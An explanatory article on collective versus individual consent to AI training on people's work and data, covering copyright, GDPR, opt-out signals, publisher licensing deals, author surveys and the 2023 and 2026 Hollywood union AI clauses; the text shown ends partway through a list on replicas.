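# Collective consent to the use of data for AI training

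## Why individuals cannot negotiate over AI training

Under collective consent to AI training, a body or procedure decides on behalf of a group of people whether a developer may use their work, voices or personal data. The body can be a trade union, a music licensing society, a trustee or a panel of citizens. Its decision binds the members of the group and sometimes people who never joined. The usual alternative is individual consent, where each person decides about their own material. A third position is that developers don't need anyone's permission.

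Developers train on material from many millions of people, and very few of them ever receive an offer they could negotiate. Interest in collective consent grew after 2023, when Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike and won contract clauses on AI.

### From upload to model

A singer's uploaded recording and a forum post about an illness can reach a model by much the same route. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes most of that route.

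1. The singer puts the recording online and accepts the platform's terms of service. Such terms often let the platform license what its users post. Reddit earns $60 million a year from Google this way, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*. Asking permission is easy here because the person is present, but the request comes inside a long contract, often years before anyone has planned the model.
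2. A developer, or a supplier to developers, copies the item. Usually an automated crawler does this. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, holds more than 250 billion of them, and scraped collections like it made up 82% of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3. Some developers have also taken books from pirate libraries, bought licences from publishers or used their own customers' conversations. At this point a developer could write to the owner, or could program the crawler to obey a refusal in the website's robots.txt file, which holds instructions for crawlers.
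3. Engineers filter, clean and merge the copies. The builders of LAION-5B, an image collection, threw out 90% of some 50 billion image-and-text pairs. Cleaning sometimes strips out the name of the author or owner along with the "next" buttons and the counts of likes. After that it is hard to work out whom to ask.
4. Training software feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and slightly shifts the model's internal numbers, called weights. It repeats this across the whole collection. Developers told the Copyright Office that the weights hold only statistical relationships. Publishers pointed to models that reproduce texts almost word for word. Training also runs in rounds, often starting with bulk web text and ending with small curated sets, so a person could in principle agree to one round and refuse another.
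5. The developer releases the model, and others may train it further. Meta published the weights of Llama 3, and Perplexity and Nvidia built their own models on them. A developer can still ask the singer's permission at this stage for particular outputs, such as a copy of her voice. Taking her recording back out of the model would require unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never used the recording.

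### Three legal grounds for objecting

A developer could ask for consent at nearly every step, but whether the law requires it to ask depends on which right the person invokes.

Copyright gives the owner of a work control over copying, and collecting data, curating it and training on it all involve copying. American developers argue that this copying is fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses. In the European Union, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets others copy lawfully accessible works for computational analysis unless the rightsholder has reserved that use in a machine-readable way, so silence counts as permission.

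The person who made a work often does not own the copyright. Under American law, an employer counts as the author of what an employee creates on the job. Whoever commissions a work can also count as its author for some kinds of work, including contributions to films, if the parties agree in writing. British law makes the employer the first owner. In much of continental Europe, authors keep their authorship but commonly sign over the economic rights by contract. So a staff journalist or a studio screenwriter may own no copyright and be unable to stop the employer from licensing the work for training. Payment also tends to go to whoever holds the rights. Of 24 major data deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, 7 paid the original creators. The other 17 paid only intermediaries, including News Corp, the academic publisher Wiley and Reddit.

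Personal data law works differently, because it protects information about an identifiable person whoever owns the copyright. The forum post about an illness is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if anyone can trace it to its writer. But consent is only one of six grounds on which the GDPR lets a company process such data. AI developers often rely on another, "legitimate interest", under which the company weighs its own interests against the person's instead of asking for consent. This use is contested, and on 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed to write it into the GDPR as a new Article 88bis. People would keep a right to object in specific cases. The agreement is a negotiating position and not yet law, and the European Parliament's own position is expected around February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an article on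 a German AI news site. Max Schrems calls the plan "a digital expropriation of Europeans" in noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from the privacy campaign group.

Rights in voice and likeness protect a person's identity. In the United States they come mostly from state law, as the "right of publicity", and many European countries have similar rights. They help a singer when someone makes a new recording in a voice like hers, which copyright does not prevent because no existing recording is copied. They are weaker against training, because the typical complaint is that a company used someone's recognisable face or voice commercially, and a model trained on ten thousand voices may never reproduce hers.

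A record label may own a song's recording, a music publisher its composition, and the singer only her voice and personal data. Permission from one of them does not give a developer permission to use what belongs to the others.

### What valid consent requires

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) has the strictest widely used definition of consent. It requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and revocable.

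Consent is "freely given" if the person could refuse without suffering for it, and "specific" if it is tied to particular purposes. For consent to be "informed", people must know at least who is processing their data and why, according to a guide to the regulation by the law firm Bird & Bird. "Unambiguous" consent requires a clear act, so silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, but withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful.

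AI training does not fit these conditions for consent well. Someone who posted on a forum in 2012 cannot have agreed specifically to the training of a chatbot that nobody had yet designed. Revoking consent stops future uses of the data but does not change models already trained on it. A copyright licence need not meet any of these conditions. It is an ordinary contract, which can run for decades with no way out, so the owner's permission can be very different from the person's consent.

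### Notices and opt-outs in practice

The standard way to collect consent online is notice and consent, in which a website tells visitors what it will do with their data and asks them to agree. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on this model and concludes that it is beyond repair. Very few users pay close attention to the notices, which are long and full of legal jargon. Many notices use designs that trick people into agreeing, and the number of them wears people down. The notices also mainly cover web tracking at the time of the visit. In an earlier study by Kyi, practitioners who wanted to use data they had already collected often relied on another legal ground because they had no practical way to go back and ask for consent.

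In AI training, the problem takes the form of the opt-out. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3,445,751 working websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026 and looked for any signal refusing AI training. Only 45,837 sites (1.3%) had one, with rates ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

Lawenda then worked out who had set each signal, mostly by matching the files against the templates of hosting and shop-software companies. Between 60% and 95% of a company's customer sites carried the refusal if the company switched it on by default, compared with at most 2.1% if owners had to switch it on themselves. A single template from Shoptet, which sells online-shop software, accounted for 78% of Czech refusals. Without it, the Czech rate would drop to 0.84%. Shoptet seems to have added the line in one release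 in August or September 2026, so thousands of shops began carrying the refusal within a few weeks, many perhaps without their owners noticing.

Lawenda's lists came from Common Crawl, which leaves out sites that block its crawler, and a random sample of Slovak domains suggested that such lists miss about a third of refusals. A missing opt-out may also be deliberate, since a shop owner may want AI assistants to find the shop. The low opt-out rates therefore don't prove that website owners approve of training, or that the owners of the other 3.4 million sites all wanted to refuse and failed. They do show fairly clearly that defaults decide most of the outcome. Website owners also often don't hold the rights to what they publish, so even a deliberate refusal may come from someone other than the rightsholder.

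### Why bargaining one by one fails

Even if everyone read the notices and knew their rights, individual negotiation would be difficult, first because the people are hard to find. Meta told the Copyright Office that it could not locate the owners of casual text such as online reviews, let alone negotiate with each of them. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, answered that licences for large quantities of content are "already readily available". Both can be right, because Getty can sell in bulk only after gathering the rights of many photographers, and nobody has done that for the writers of restaurant reviews.

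Negotiating with individuals can cost more than the data itself, because the price of one item is usually tiny. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report prices of €0.30 to €2 for an independent music track. If a developer's employee costs €30 an hour and needs ten minutes to find the musician, send an offer, answer one question and record the reply, the negotiation costs €5, before counting the musician's own time. (The wage and the time are assumptions, and low ones.) The music company Rightsify told the Copyright Office that a commercially viable model of professional quality needs at least a million songs. At that scale, the developer would spend €5 million on negotiations to buy between €300,000 and €2 million worth of music. The negotiations would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for a hundred people.

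An automated form would cut the cost to almost nothing, but a musician who can only accept or refuse its terms has not negotiated. The cost of negotiating is also much less of an obstacle for expensive works. HarperCollins licensed books for training at $5,000 a title, half of it for the author, which is enough to pay for a few hours of discussion. Negotiation is also affordable when a developer particularly wants a star's voice.

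Everyone else has little bargaining power because their data is worth little. A model trained without one forum user's posts will be practically the same, so the company loses almost nothing if that user refuses. Reddit's $60 million a year, split among a hundred million users (a round number for illustration), would come to 60 cents each, which is too little to bargain with. Kyi and colleagues, drawing on the researcher Jonathan Zong, also argue that one person's refusal does not change how a company collects data from everyone else.

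The last problem is that data about one person often reveals something about others, which would be true even if negotiation were free and every post were valuable. A post about a hereditary illness concerns the writer's brothers and sisters, and a group chat contains the words of everyone in it. If one member of the chat agrees to training, the others lose control of their words without ever seeing a notice, and a member who refuses cannot stop another from handing over the same messages. Small groups may be able to sort this out. In one experiment that Kyi and colleagues cite, participants who negotiated over shared privacy preferences reached agreement in 97.5% of scenarios, in a little over three minutes. It is hard to see how that would work for everyone a large forum affects.

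### Bodies that could act for many people

Pooling cuts the number of conversations. The U.S. Copyright Office expects collective licensing to turn "thousands or even millions of transactions" into a manageable number. People have built or proposed quite different arrangements for this:

- A union can sign a collective bargaining agreement, a contract with employers that sets minimum terms for everyone employed under it.
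- A collecting society licenses many rightsholders' works together, often through one blanket licence for its whole repertoire, and shares out the fees.
- An extended collective licence is a collecting society's licence that a law stretches to rightsholders who never joined, usually with a right to opt out.
- A statutory licence is permission that the law itself grants in return for payment, and rightsholders cannot refuse it.
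- In a class-action settlement, a few claimants settle a lawsuit for everyone in the same position, except those who opt out.
- A data trust puts data, or rights over it, in the hands of a trustee who owes the people concerned a legal duty of loyalty.
- A data cooperative belongs to the people who pool their data in it, and they govern it.
- A community, such as an Indigenous people, can decide through its own institutions, and a consent assembly would leave the decision to a randomly selected panel after study and discussion.

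All of these reduce the cost of asking. Whether the answer counts as anyone's permission depends on four further questions.

A body's mandate, meaning its authority to act for the people it binds, comes from their choosing it. Merchants chose Shoptet to supply shop software, which is weak grounds for treating the company's default setting as their decision about AI.

Is the body loyal to them? A publisher that keeps the whole training fee has negotiated, but for itself.

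One test of collective consent is whether members can end the use of their data by leaving the group. This is the group version of revocability, and it is a demanding test, because resigning from a society after the developer has finished training may have no effect on the trained model.

A collective body cannot stop a developer from training by refusing permission if the developer could lawfully train on the same material without asking, or has already scraped another copy. In those cases, the body is bargaining over access, goodwill or protection from a lawsuit.

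## The case that only the individual can consent

On the strictest view of AI training, a developer may use a person's work, voice or personal data only if that person has agreed. The argument is that reading someone's letters or copying her voice without asking wrongs her. Her agreement makes the same act acceptable, but other people's agreement does not. If nine tenants in a building let a film crew into their flats, the crew still may not enter the tenth tenant's flat, even if the nine chose sensibly and the fee is good.

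A defender of this view can accept consent given through an agent. If a novelist tells her literary agent to accept any offer above $5,000 from a particular developer, the decision is still hers when the agent signs. The view rules out bodies that decide for her by majority vote, or because a law has put her under their authority. Joining a collecting society doesn't count as consent either, unless she understood when she joined that it might license her books for AI. Many British writers, for example, joined theirs to collect photocopying fees.

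The difficulty or expense of asking doesn't remove the need for consent. Nobody owes a company a commercially viable model, and a developer who can't find a work's owner can leave the work out. Applied strictly, the rule also keeps a group chat out of training unless everyone in it agrees. A defender of the rule has to accept that a great deal of ordinary online text would go unused, including text whose writers wouldn't have minded.

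### Conscience and moral rights

Some people refuse consent for reasons that payment can't address. They may object to AI's environmental impact, or to how developers got their earlier data. *A Brave New World?* reports a 2024 survey of members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), a British collecting society for writers. One respondent asked, "How can I choose compensation for something I don't agree with?" Doubling the fee would not help this writer, because the society would still be making her take part in something she thinks is wrong.

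Many copyright systems already reserve some decisions for the author. They recognise moral rights, which protect the author's personal tie to the work, as well as economic rights, which the author can sell. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, authors keep two moral rights even after selling their economic rights: the right to claim authorship and the right to object to distortions that harm their honour or reputation. German law also lets authors revoke a licence if the work no longer reflects their convictions, provided they compensate the licence holder.

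Moral rights support the principle that only the individual can consent, but they do little to help authors stop training. Training a model on a novel doesn't usually produce a mutilated copy that anyone sees. British law also lets authors waive these rights in a contract, and American federal law grants them only for some visual art.

### What a representative can do under data protection law

The strongest legal support for this view is the GDPR's definition of consent as an indication of "the data subject's wishes", meaning the wishes of the person the data describes.

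Other people can act for the data subject. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, she can mandate a non-profit body such as noyb to complain to a regulator and to take the regulator or the company to court. The body can also claim compensation for her if national law allows. Member states may let such bodies complain and sue without a mandate, though not for compensation. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's regulators, accepts in its guidance that an agent with proof of authority can ask a company for a copy of her data. California's privacy law lets residents appoint an agent to tell businesses to stop selling their data.

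The GDPR expressly names only one person who can consent for someone else, the parent or guardian of a younger child who uses an online service. It doesn't forbid adults from appointing an agent, and lawyers disagree about how far an agent's consent could count, but the conditions for valid consent leave an agent little room to decide. Suppose the members of a health-data cooperative sign a form letting its board consent to any AI training it thinks beneficial. They don't know which company will use their records or what for, so their consent is neither specific nor informed. If the form instead names the developer, the model and the purpose, the consent is probably valid, but then each member has made the decision and the board only passes it on.

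So a representative can fight an unlawful use much more easily than it can make a use lawful. Copyright is similar. The Bookseller reported that the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, wrote to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other companies on behalf of its 12,000 members, saying they "do not authorise" the use of their works. A member who wanted to sell a licence could presumably still do so. Had the society granted permission in everyone's name, members who objected would have lost the ability to refuse.

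These limits on consent don't hold back a developer that relies on "legitimate interest" instead.

### Deals made without the authors

In May 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, disclosed that it had sold Microsoft access to its authors' research in a deal worth about $10 million in its first year. Authors told The Bookseller that the publisher hadn't informed them, had given them no chance to opt out and was paying them nothing extra. One of them, Ruth Alison Clemens, pointed out that a later opt-out would hardly help, since authors can't opt out of a deal they don't know about. An author with Routledge, a Taylor & Francis imprint, wrote "I would never have agreed to this usage" in *Routledge Sells Out Authors to AI* (2024), a post for TAA, an association of textbook and academic authors.

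Taylor & Francis may well have had the legal right to make the sale, because academic authors often sign over their copyright. The individualist objects that the company could license the books without their authors having agreed to it. The complaints come from authors angry enough to speak up, so they don't show how many of the rest minded. But asking was clearly possible, since Cambridge University Press sought permission from 20,000 of its authors, according to The Bookseller.

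Organisations that authors join voluntarily can also misjudge their members. In October 2026 the Society of Authors launched a charter on the ethical use of generative AI, with authors' bodies from Australia, New Zealand and Canada among the signatories. Although the charter was a voluntary code for publishers and others and licensed nobody's work, the novelist KJ Charles complained in *Ethical GenAI and the Society of Authors* that the organisations had not consulted their members and "just signed it in our names". A week after the launch the society withdrew from its own charter to listen to members, as Davis (2026) announced in *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries*. Members got that decision reversed quickly, but they could not have done the same with a model that a developer had already trained.

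### The HarperCollins offer

In November 2024, HarperCollins wrote to thousands of authors of older nonfiction books, asking permission before licensing their titles to an AI company for three years. It would include a book only if the author opted in, and the author would receive half of the $5,000 fee for each title. According to Publishers Weekly (2024), authors gave permission through a one-off addendum to their contracts, which gave the publisher no lasting AI rights. The AI company also agreed to limit what its model could reproduce to 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book's text, according to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*.

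When his agent forwarded him the offer for a picture book, the writer Daniel Kibblesmith posted the offer online and called it "Abominable." By the individualist's standard the process worked, because he could keep the book out by saying no.

HarperCollins's offer to its authors worked less well as informed consent because the publisher didn't name the buyer, which Bloomberg reported to be Microsoft. Robert Gottlieb, who chairs the literary agency Trident Media Group, told Publishers Weekly that most of the agency's authors were uneasy, largely because they didn't know who they were dealing with. Copyright law accepts consent on those terms, though data protection law would not. Gottlieb also doubted that the license's three-year term meant much if nobody could untrain the model afterwards.

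HarperCollins doesn't seem to have published how many authors accepted its offer. Its chief executive, Brian Murray, gave no further details of the agreement in remarks that Publishers Weekly (2024) reported that December. Without that number, the offer shows that a large publisher can ask its authors one by one, but it is little evidence of what they want.

### Surveys of writers

Three surveys give a better idea, though all polled writers and people in publishing, and performers may think differently. ALCS ran a survey from June to August 2024 and received 13,574 replies. It has a stake in the answers because it would run the licence it was asking about. *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington and colleagues, 2025) reports a Macquarie University survey of 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors, conducted in November and December 2024. The society supported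 the project. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* describes a survey of 258 published novelists and 74 agents and other publishing professionals, conducted between February and May 2025. Clementine Collett, a researcher at the university, ran it in partnership with the Institute for the Future of Work.

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
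| ALCS | Should you "be asked for your permission" before training? | 91% yes, 3% no |
| ALCS | If ALCS secured payment for training, and case-by-case licensing were not viable, would you want to be part of it? | 81% yes, 5% no, 14% it depends |
| ALCS | Would you expect to be able to opt out of any licensing scheme? | 72% yes, 5% no, 23% don't know |
| ALCS | Would you be "happy to support a licence" for AI training? | 48% yes, 17% no, 35% not sure |
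| Liang and colleagues | Would you allow training on your existing works? | 79% no, with or without payment |
| University of Cambridge | What would you do under an opt-out law? | 93% of novelists would probably or definitely opt out |
| University of Cambridge | Opt-in or opt-out? | 86% of all respondents prefer opt-in |
| University of Cambridge | Who should handle licensing? | 48% of novelists choose a union, society or similar body |

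Large majorities want to be asked first, but answers on collective licensing depend heavily on the wording. ALCS's report presents the 81% as support for licensing, but the question assumed that the society had already secured the money and that individual deals weren't practical. Among the same people, support for a licence that permits training fell to 48%. At least 4,500 of them wanted a share of the payments but weren't willing to endorse the licence. They seem to want compensation for something they expect to happen anyway.

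It is harder to explain why only 17% opposed a training licence in Britain while 79% refused outright in Australia. The British respondents were members of ALCS, which exists to collect money for them, and almost a third were academics. The Australian sample was small and self-selected, and respondents were asked about permission for their own work, with no collecting society involved. The differences in who was surveyed and what they were asked probably both matter, and neither figure should be taken as the view of authors in general.

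For the individualist, the size of the majority does not matter. In the ALCS survey, 2,324 people said no to a training licence, and they would still not have agreed even if the other 11,250 respondents had all said yes.

### A right without bargaining power

HarperCollins's authors could refuse its AI offer but not negotiate it. InsideHook's *HarperCollins Criticized for AI Offer to Writers* describes the $2,500 as nonnegotiable, and the publisher and the buyer had settled the price and the term before they approached most authors. The main reply to the individualist is that a personal right to consent gives someone with no bargaining power only the choice to accept or refuse standard terms. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, praised HarperCollins for asking but thought the publisher's half was far too much. It said a publisher should keep roughly an agent's commission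 plus the cost of any extra work. At a typical commission of 15%, the author would have received up to $4,250 a title instead of $2,500, but no author acting alone could have insisted on the difference.

Many creators don't get a form to sign. Serena Dederding of the Copyright Licensing Agency, a British collecting society, told a UK Parliament committee in December 2025 that direct deals tend to involve the larger AI developers and the larger publishers and media organisations. Many other rightsholders can't yet get such deals.

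How much the reply weakens the case depends on why a writer would refuse. A writer who objects on principle loses nothing from a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because she would refuse at any price. The reply applies more strongly to writers who would sell on decent terms but have no way to get them.

Writers who fear replacement are in the worst position. One ALCS respondent wrote, "I do not want to train AI to take my job". Liang and colleagues recount that after the Melbourne publisher Black Inc. asked its authors for permission to license their books, the novelist Laura Jean McKay compared the request to "being asked to sign our own death warrant". But withholding one's own scripts or novels won't prevent replacement if the developer can train on enough of everyone else's. Preventing it would take a refusal by many people at once, and each colleague's freedom to say yes is an obstacle to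 that.

### Collective terms, individual choice

Some organisations try to combine the two by setting minimum terms together and letting each person decide whether to take part. The Authors Guild publishes model contract clauses, updated in May 2026, that bar AI use of a book without the author's consent and require fair compensation for any specific use the author licenses. The Guild has also partnered with Created by Humans, a licensing start-up that authors join individually. More than 100 had signed up by January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). ALCS wants a collective licence, but it said in a paper for policymakers that the market must rest on "choice not compulsion". The Cambridge results fit this position well, since most respondents wanted opt-in and the novelists most often chose a collective body to handle the licences.

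Individual choice is weaker when silence counts as agreement, as in the Anthropic book settlement, which bound authors who never replied. A stricter form of collective licensing would have the collecting society negotiate the price, then license only the books whose authors say yes. This would shrink the catalogue and add paperwork, which is manageable for books but not for most forum posts.

The minimum terms also need someone to enforce them. A model clause binds only a publisher that signs it, and a first-time author may not dare to insist on it. Most American book authors are self-employed, and competition law generally stops self-employed people from fixing their fees together, though it doesn't stop employees from bargaining through a union. In Hollywood, the actors' union has agreed minimum terms with the studios that individual performers can't sign away. Making a digital replica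 of a performer still generally requires that performer's consent.

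## The case for union bargaining, and the Hollywood studio contracts

Studio screenwriters, unlike most novelists, don't own what they write, and the studio also owns footage of the actors. If a developer wants to train on a television series, the studio can agree without asking anyone who wrote, directed or acted in it. So a rule that only the copyright owner may consent leaves the decision to the employer in film and television.

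Unions answer that writers and actors can still withhold their labour if they do it together. A studio can replace one writer who won't sign, but it couldn't replace all of them when they went on strike in 2023. That year, strikes by the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA shut down the industry for a combined 191 days, according to *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*, an article in the Hollywood news outlet TheWrap.

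Collective terms also stop members from undercutting one another. Suppose a producer asks twenty actors auditioning for a small part to let the studio reuse their faces for nothing. Each might prefer to refuse, but each knows the part may go to someone who agrees. If a union contract forbids free reuse, the twenty can compete on acting instead. The contract does take away an actor's freedom to accept the offer, as an individualist would object. The union would reply that most actors would have accepted only because they feared someone else would.

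American playwrights, by contrast, keep the copyright in their plays, but their guild can't bargain as a union because they aren't employees.

Screenwriters generally can't sue a developer who copies their scripts, because they don't own the copyright. In December 2024, after The Atlantic reported that AI developers had trained on subtitles from tens of thousands of films and television episodes, the WGA's leaders wrote to the major studios urging them to take legal action. They argued that the studios hold some rights in original scripts in trust for the writers and so have a duty to defend those rights. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery sued it that September. Those lawsuits centre on the studios' famous characters, so the letter probably had little to do with them, and any damages would go to the studios.

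### Who a union contract binds

Among employers, a collective bargaining agreement binds only the companies that sign it. The Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) sets out the union's current contract with the studios, which runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. The studios bargain through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which signed for hundreds of named companies, including Paramount Pictures Corporation, Columbia Pictures Industries and Amazon Studios LLC. Other producers can apply to become signatories.

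American labour law makes a recognised union the exclusive representative of everyone in the group it bargains for, including people who never joined or who voted against the deal. In their 2026 contract with SAG-AFTRA, for example, the studios recognised the union as the choreographers' exclusive representative, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The contract now automatically covers a choreographer whom a signatory hires. Individuals can usually still negotiate terms above the contract's minimum.

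The union can also give up rights on behalf of the people it represents. In the 2026 contract, the WGA waived a 2025 California law, the Workplace Know Your Rights Act, for itself and for all "writers employed under the MBA" (the contract). The Directors Guild of America (DGA) signed a similar waiver (AMPTP, 2026). An older WGA clause covers rights that some writers of original film scripts keep. In certain disputed cases, the guild has 90 days after the final decision on screen credits to claim those rights for a writer, and if it misses the deadline, the writer loses the claim.

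A guild that can waive a state law for its writers could presumably also permit or refuse AI training on their scripts if the studios agreed to give it that power, which they haven't so far.

### The 2023 clauses

The directors settled first, in June 2023. Under their contract generative AI "does not constitute a person", as TheWrap's *DGA Wins AI Protections, Bans Live Ammo on Set* reported, so a studio can't assign a director's duties to it. The writers won similar terms that September, after a 148-day strike. AI-generated text doesn't count as literary material, so a studio can't use a chatbot's draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay. A studio also can't make a writer use AI, and it must tell a writer when it hands over AI-generated text. These clauses protect jobs and credit but don't restrict what a studio does with finished scripts as data.

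The WGA reserved the right to argue that training AI on its members' material is already unlawful or a breach of the contract. This neither grants nor refuses permission. If a studio trained a model on covered scripts, the guild could bring a claim, and an arbitrator might have to decide whether clauses written for reruns and sequels also forbid training. The guild doesn't seem to have brought such a claim.

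The actors got more, but for a different kind of use. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), the contract that ended their strike, took effect on 9 November 2023. SAG-AFTRA credited its gains, including the AI clauses, to 118 days of "collective resolve". The main AI clauses require consent and payment for digital replicas, which are AI or other digital copies of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness. An "employment-based" replica is one a studio makes of an actor it has hired, typically by scanning her on set. An "independently created" replica is one the studio didn't make that way, such as a copy the performer already had.

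To get consent, a studio must give the performer a "reasonably specific description" of how it intends to use her digital replica. A note that the replica will appear in the scene where her character falls from a bridge should pass. Permission for any use in any production should fail, because it isn't specific. Descriptions in between, such as "additional scenes in season two as the story requires", are harder to judge. If the studio uses the replica in the film she was hired for, it pays her for the days she would have worked if she had played the scenes herself. After a performer's death, whoever holds the rights can consent, or the union can if nobody can find that person. This is one of the few cases where the union itself gives permission.

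In all other cases the decision stays with the individual, who often needs the work too much to refuse. A producer may decline to hire a performer who won't agree to a replica, and consent given under that threat would hardly count as "freely given" in the GDPR's sense. A star can have the clause struck from her contract, but someone hired for a day is unlikely to try. The union has secured day performers a fee and a description of the use, but no protection against losing the job if they refuse.

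None of this applied to training. A studio that wanted to put an actress's face into a new scene had to ask her, but it could train a model on the same footage without her consent.

### The 2026 training clause for writers

The 2026 WGA deal does not ban AI training without payment, though some accounts say it does. The new terms are in paragraph G of Article 72, which covers generative AI ("GAI").

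The contract requires each studio to meet the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to review information about how the studio uses and plans to use generative AI in making films and series.

The other part concerns licences. A company must give the guild written notice if it grants a paid licence that lets a "non-affiliated third party" use covered scripts to train a "public-facing commercially available GAI system". This applies only if the training is "for the purpose of creating new outputs". If the guild then asks, the company must "meet to discuss" the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

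All of these conditions must hold before a studio owes the guild even a letter, so a good deal falls outside the clause:

| Condition | Example outside the clause |
|---|---|
| The company grants a licence | A developer copies scripts or subtitles from the web without asking |
| The licensee is not an affiliate | Amazon Studios lets its parent company train a model on its scripts, or a studio trains its own |
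| The company receives compensation | A studio hands over scripts for free |
| The system is public-facing and commercially available | A supplier trains a private model that only the studio's staff can use |
| The purpose is to create new outputs | A developer trains a model to sort scripts by genre |

It's unclear whether a studio's free use of a video generator, taken instead of money, would count as "compensation", which the paragraph doesn't define. It's also unclear whether the clause covers a licence for finished episodes without the scripts. The contract refers to "literary material", but in its summary for members the Writers Guild of America says the clause also covers "the produced projects based on those scripts". The guild's reading is reasonable, since an episode contains its script's dialogue, but the guild also warns that the contract prevails if it differs from the summary.

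Even a licence that meets every condition leaves the studio with a lot of freedom. Suppose a studio licenses 500 scripts to an outside chatbot developer for $10 million. It has to notify the guild, but the clause sets no deadline, so the deal may have closed and training begun before the guild is told. The studio doesn't have to tell the scripts' writers anything. The guild requests a meeting and signs a confidentiality agreement, which may stop it from telling those writers the price. If the guild asks for a share of the money at the meeting, the studio can refuse to pay anything and still comply with paragraph G.

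TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* described the guild as able to negotiate compensation at these meetings. Under American labour law, that would be a much stronger right than a promise of discussion, which binds the employer only to hold the discussion. An employer with a duty to bargain must negotiate in good faith, supply relevant information and generally hold off on changes until the talks reach deadlock.

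The guild may have stronger rights outside the paragraph. Paragraph G preserves the companies' rights and whatever rights the guild has under the National Labor Relations Act, the main American law on unions, including the right to seek information it needs to enforce the AI article. So the guild can still argue that the Act obliges studios to bargain over training licences, though the studios can dispute this.

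The 2023 reservation also survives, because the 2026 agreement changed only paragraph G of the article. It may conflict with the revised paragraph. A studio could argue that the guild accepted that studios may grant training licences when it agreed to a procedure for them. The guild could reply that asking to be told about a licence doesn't mean approving it.

The notice is still useful. Taylor & Francis's authors complained that their publisher never told them about its deal with Microsoft. A studio that didn't tell the WGA about a comparable sale would be in breach of its contract with the union.

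### The actors' and directors' versions

SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract, which runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, has almost the same clause for performances. According to the Association of Talent Agents, a producer must notify the union if an unaffiliated company pays it for using performances to train a public-facing, commercially available system. On request, the producer must also meet to discuss the licence, again "including remuneration, if any". But an individual actor has no right to keep her performance out of the licence.

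The same contract does limit the use of some other recordings and data. Producers may use an audition recording, including one the actor filmed at home, only for casting. They may not use performers' fingerprints, palmprints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film, except in security systems such as door scanners. On a plain reading, these rules keep audition tapes out of AI training, and biometric data out of any training that isn't for the film. SAG-AFTRA could evidently get studios to accept limits on how they used material with little resale value, but it got no such limit for the film footage, which AI developers would pay for.

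Accounts of the directors' clause differ, but the directors most likely got the same promise to meet and discuss that the writers and actors did. *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*, a news report, says the studios agreed to "bargain" over any compensation due to directors when the studios license material for training. But it also calls this consistent with the writers' and actors' terms, which promise only discussion. The Miami Herald's *DGA's board backs tentative contract with major studios* mentions only a duty to notify the guild. The employment law firm Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* describes the licensing term as a transparency obligation. The Directors Guild of America's *DGA National Board Unanimously Approves Tentative New Agreement* (2026) leaves training licences out of its list of highlights, which would be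 odd if the guild had won a right to bargain over the money.

They did better on AI used in their own productions. Their 2026 contract renews the 2023 rules and gives directors control over AI-generated footage. Studios must also tell directors, while negotiating to hire them, whether and how a project will use AI.

### Why the studios refused to set a fee

None of the three contracts sets a price for training. The AMPTP argued that there was nothing yet to price. People with knowledge of the WGA talks told TheWrap that no studio was about to launch a licensing partnership, partly because Disney's partnership with OpenAI had collapsed when OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora. In the directors' talks too, the AMPTP refused to share revenue from public-facing AI models. Insiders told TheWrap that the studios hadn't yet worked out how to earn tangible income from such licences and didn't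 want to negotiate over hypothetical deals.

The unions could have asked for a percentage of licensing revenue, even though nobody could have named a sensible price per script. The WGA contract already uses a percentage for sales of uncertain size. When a studio licenses certain streaming dramas to free television abroad, the writers get 1.2% of the revenue above a threshold, according to the Writers Guild of America. Ignoring any threshold, 1.2% of the imaginary $10 million licence for 500 scripts would be $120,000, or $240 a script, whereas HarperCollins's authors were offered $2,500 a book. The unions would presumably have asked for more than 1.2%, but the two sides could have agreed a formula before any deal existed.

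Waiting was also in the studios' interest. A percentage of licensing revenue costs them nothing today, when there is none to share, but it would become expensive if licensing took off. Any discussion before 2030 will probably happen without a serious strike threat, since union contracts normally bar strikes while they are in force. The unions accepted four-year terms instead of the usual three, in a bargaining round where their health plans were a leading priority.

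### Replicas and synthetics in 2026

SAG-AFTRA got much further on what studios may produce with AI. Several of its 2026 changes close gaps in the 2023 replica rules, according to the Association of Talent Agents:

- A studio can now build a replica from the film's ordinary footage, without scanning anyone. Such a replica gets the same protection as one made from a scan.
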